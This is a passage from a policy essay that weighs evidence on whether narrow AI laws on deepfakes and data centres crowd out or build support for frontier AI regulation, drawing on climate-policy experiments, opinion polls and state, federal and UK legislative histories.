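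Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, adapted Werfel's checklist in a study of 3,373 American adults. They described a carbon tax as paid either by individuals, at about $60 a month for the average consumer, or by polluting industries. The checklist reduced support only when individuals would pay and respondents had not connected their actions to their values. Support for the tax rose when people wrote a sentence or two about how saving energy reflected who they were.

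Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, found no crowding out in two experiments. The first involved 303 people in Iran and 308 students in Australia, and the second about 625 Australian adults. In the second, some participants rated eight things individuals could do about energy use, some rated eight government policies, and others took a science quiz. All three groups then supported government policies to a similar degree.

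That null result is reassuring, but it concerns lifestyle changes. The 2019 experiments are the closer comparison because the green default and the carbon tax were both government policies, as are a deepfake law and a frontier law. Those experiments found the larger effect.

All of these experiments measure satisfaction. The best evidence for distraction comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Ghasemi and colleagues cite a finding that people remained as concerned about climate change as before, but that they and the media paid less attention to it. A long fight over data centres could similarly draw attention away from frontier AI without changing how concerned people say they are in polls.

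There is also evidence that an adopted law can build support for others. When England introduced a charge for plastic bags in 2015, researchers surveyed the same people before the charge, a month later and six months later. *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior* reports that people who became more supportive of the bag charge also tended to become more supportive of charges on plastic bottles and excessive packaging. The researchers also asked about a higher fuel tax but report no such link for it. This is only a correlation, and people who were already becoming more concerned about the environment might have come to support all three charges anyway. Still, the study measured responses to a real law. That law visibly affected people's shopping every week, whereas a takedown law is invisible to anyone who never needs it.

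### Whether voters see one problem or several

The savings default and fuel tax cases suggest that one measure crowds out or builds support for another only when people see both as answers to the same problem. Someone who sees a fake nude as sexual abuse and a data centre as a threat to their electricity bill has no reason to change their mind about frontier regulation when either law passes, but someone who sees both as "AI" might do so. If Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center is right that voters increasingly connect these issues, narrow laws have more potential both to help and to harm frontier laws.

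Carbon taxes and frontier AI laws also differ in who pays. A carbon tax makes petrol and heating more expensive, which gives voters a personal reason to prefer the easy alternative, while a duty to test frontier models falls on a handful of companies. Sparkman and colleagues found no loss of support when industry would pay. This suggests that crowding out would be weaker for AI than for carbon, at least until the companies persuaded voters that safety rules would lead to job losses or higher prices.

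Three experiments on AI come reasonably close to the question. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), researchers told some Americans about campaigns that had used AI to deceive voters. Of these, 38% supported stopping all AI development and use, compared with 29% of those who read nothing about deception. So learning about a narrow harm increased support for a very broad restriction.

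Energy seems to work in a similar way. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed some of their 2,142 American participants a text on AI's electricity use and emissions. On a scale from −100 to 100, the text raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points, from 42. It also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by about 10 points, although it discussed only the environment. But the researchers didn't ask about safety testing or any other frontier duty, so this is evidence of greater pessimism about AI in general, not of greater support for frontier laws.

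The remaining experiment tested whether attention to large risks reduces concern about smaller ones. Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about AI's current harms. People can evidently hold both concerns at once, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises the work, points out that this doesn't show how institutions divide their money, expertise and time.

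Participants in all three studies learned about a problem, whereas Masley worries about what happens when people learn that politicians have acted. Campaigning for a deepfake law could raise support for frontier regulation, and passing the law could then lower it again. No published experiment seems to separate the two effects. Researchers could do so cheaply by telling half the participants that the TAKE IT DOWN Act had become law, then asking everyone whether developers should have to test their models for dangerous abilities. With about 1,100 participants, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 70% to 62%.

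### Nearly fifty states and three

Nearly every American state prohibits sexual deepfakes, but only California, New York and Illinois have frontier laws. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) examines 63 state laws on AI-made intimate images, a total higher than the number of states because some have passed several. If a deepfake law were enough to produce a frontier law, more than forty other states should have a frontier law by now or be close to passing one.

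Counting states can't show whether deepfake laws help frontier laws pass. All three states with frontier laws had deepfake laws first, but so did almost every other state. If 47 of the 50 states had deepfake laws and these had no influence on frontier legislation, three states picked at random would still all have one 83% of the time. A fair test would need a good number of states without deepfake laws, and hardly any are left.

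Comparing early and late adopters is a little more informative. Virginia, Texas and California all passed deepfake laws in 2019, so they have had the longest time to build on them. Of the three, only California went on to pass a frontier law. But California is also home to most leading American developers and has a large legislature with professional staff, so its early deepfake law may have had little to do with its frontier law.

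Some states have tightened their deepfake laws and moved them closer to developers. A 2025 Arkansas law lets the attorney general sue a provider or developer of image-generation technology. A Tennessee law from the same year applies to people who produce software designed to make the prohibited material, and Minnesota's ban on nudification tools followed in May 2026. This looks like the escalation that sequencing theory predicts, from the person who posts an image to the company that supplies the tool. But the three states have gone further only against the same harm, and none has passed a frontier law.

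Asking a committee to study AI may be a more useful first step than passing a narrow law. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states that have set up such a study, 18 of which have published reports, and cites research in which states with these committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws on AI. The committees may not be the cause, since legislatures that are keen to act on AI may do both. But a committee can study deepfakes and frontier models together, and setting one up doesn't let anyone claim that the problem is solved.

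### Who wrote the laws in California, New York and Illinois

Marc Berman, a member of the state assembly, wrote California's 2019 deepfake laws. One let people sue over sexual deepfakes, and the other restricted deceptive videos of candidates in the 60 days before an election. Scott Wiener wrote the frontier AI bill SB 1047 and, after Governor Newsom vetoed it, SB 53. Neither bill borrows anything obvious from the text of Berman's laws.

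The coalitions overlap more than the sponsors do. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported Berman's law on sexual deepfakes and, five years later, SB 1047. Encode, a youth-led AI advocacy group, joined the 2024 campaign against the deepfake supply chain and officially sponsored both of Wiener's bills. These are signs of a shared base of support, but Encode worked on deepfakes and SB 1047 in the same year, so it did not need to win on one before starting on the other.

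The episode that best fits Masley's worry also happened in California. On 17 September 2024 Newsom signed new laws on election deepfakes, and two days later he signed others on sexual deepfakes and the marking of AI content. On 29 September he vetoed SB 1047. The veto announcement noted that he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days. This gave him a long list of narrow laws to show anyone who accused him of ignoring AI, much like the long checklists in Werfel's surveys.

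The 17 laws didn't necessarily cause the veto. Newsom gave other reasons, the bill had powerful opponents, and he might have vetoed it even without the other AI bills. If the narrow laws did make the veto easier to defend, the effect lasted only a year, because he signed SB 53 in September 2025, though it was much weaker than the bill he had vetoed.

In New York, the same two legislators worked on both kinds of law. Assembly member Alex Bores, who trained as a computer scientist, introduced the RAISE Act and the Stop Deepfakes Act in March 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored both in the Senate. The Stop Deepfakes Act would require companies to attach provenance data to AI-made content. It had not become law when the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June. New York already had a 2023 law against sharing sexual deepfakes, but that was the work of another senator, Michelle Hinchey.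 This suggests that one knowledgeable legislator can be useful on several AI issues, but not that the narrow law has to come first.

Since 2024, Illinois has let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, but its frontier law, SB 315, borrows mainly from the frontier laws of California and New York. So in all three states, the clearest influence on the frontier law is an earlier frontier bill.

### Washington and London

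A vote for a narrow AI law may reveal little about a legislator's other views. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was the lead Senate sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, co-sponsored it. Working together on deepfakes did not bring them closer on the rest of AI policy. Within weeks of the act becoming law, Cruz was leading an unsuccessful push for a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which Klobuchar opposed.

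Large technology companies, including Meta and Google, also supported the Act. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein warn that corporate opponents of regulation have long promoted small remedies aimed at individuals to distract from larger reforms. A company could use deepfake laws in this way. But any company that cares about its reputation would support a ban on fake nudes, so the support alone is poor evidence of such a strategy.

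Representative Don Beyer is a more encouraging example. He introduced the House bill on data centres' environmental reports and now co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues say has more than two dozen members from both parties. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. However, Beyer's reporting bill hasn't passed, so this example, like New York's, shows a legislator working on several AI issues at once rather than a narrow law building support for frontier laws.

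Working on narrow bills may also make legislators protective of their committees' role in AI policy. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their committees' authority. A committee that has handled deepfakes or energy for years has staff who know the subject, but its leader also has a reason to oppose giving frontier AI to another panel.

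Britain has strict deepfake offences but no frontier law. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes, and Parliament later made it a crime to create them. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but after more than two years in government it has not introduced a bill. Press reports in 2025 attributed the delay to ministers' wish to stay in step with the Trump administration. That wish is enough to explain the delay even if the deepfake laws did not reduce support for a frontier law, and passing more deepfake offences would not remove it.

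### What the polls asked

Opposition to data centres would help frontier regulation more directly if it came from fear of AI. A poll by Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, let opponents explain their reasons in their own words. Masley reports that very few wrote anything resembling a concern about AI safety. He concludes that most of the backlash is about the buildings, but adds that the opponents could still become allies.

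Open questions like this one show what is most on people's minds. Someone worried about both his electricity bill and uncontrolled AI may write only about the bill, but tick both if given a list. So the poll is good evidence that AI safety isn't driving the opposition, but weaker evidence that opponents don't care about it.

NBC's exit poll from November 2026 seems more favourable to frontier regulation. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, and they read this as an apparent mandate to address AI policy. But the question, as they describe it, combined AI and data centres, so it would count a voter angry about a substation next door, one who feared extinction, and one who wanted more data centres for the jobs. Legislators can't tell from the total which of these voters a frontier law would please. Pollsters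 could find out by asking about the two subjects separately, and then asking whether a ban on new data centres would make rules for frontier models less necessary.

### Eight years for a popular law

The first widely known deepfakes appeared on Reddit in late 2017. States began to legislate in 2019, but Congress didn't make publishing sexual deepfakes a federal crime until May 2025, seven and a half years after the problem became public. The removal duty started a year later. Congress could have drawn on the laws against intimate-image abuse that states had been passing since the early 2010s. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that a related federal bill, the SHIELD Act, failed in 2023.

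The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2. If a law this popular took more than seven years, waiting for narrow laws to succeed before turning to frontier developers could take much longer. Frontier legislation has moved faster where legislators took it up directly. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, and before the federal Act required any platform to remove a deepfake.

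The models have improved faster still. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recent estimates of the doubling time are nearer four months. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would probably have about two years to retain a verifier. In that time, task length would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubled every four. The tasks are mostly in software, and longer ones aren't necessarily more dangerous, but the verifiers would be checking very different models from the ones Congress had in mind.

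Waiting to see whether a narrow law works before introducing a frontier bill would add to those two years. Legislators can avoid this delay by introducing both bills in the same session, as Bores did.
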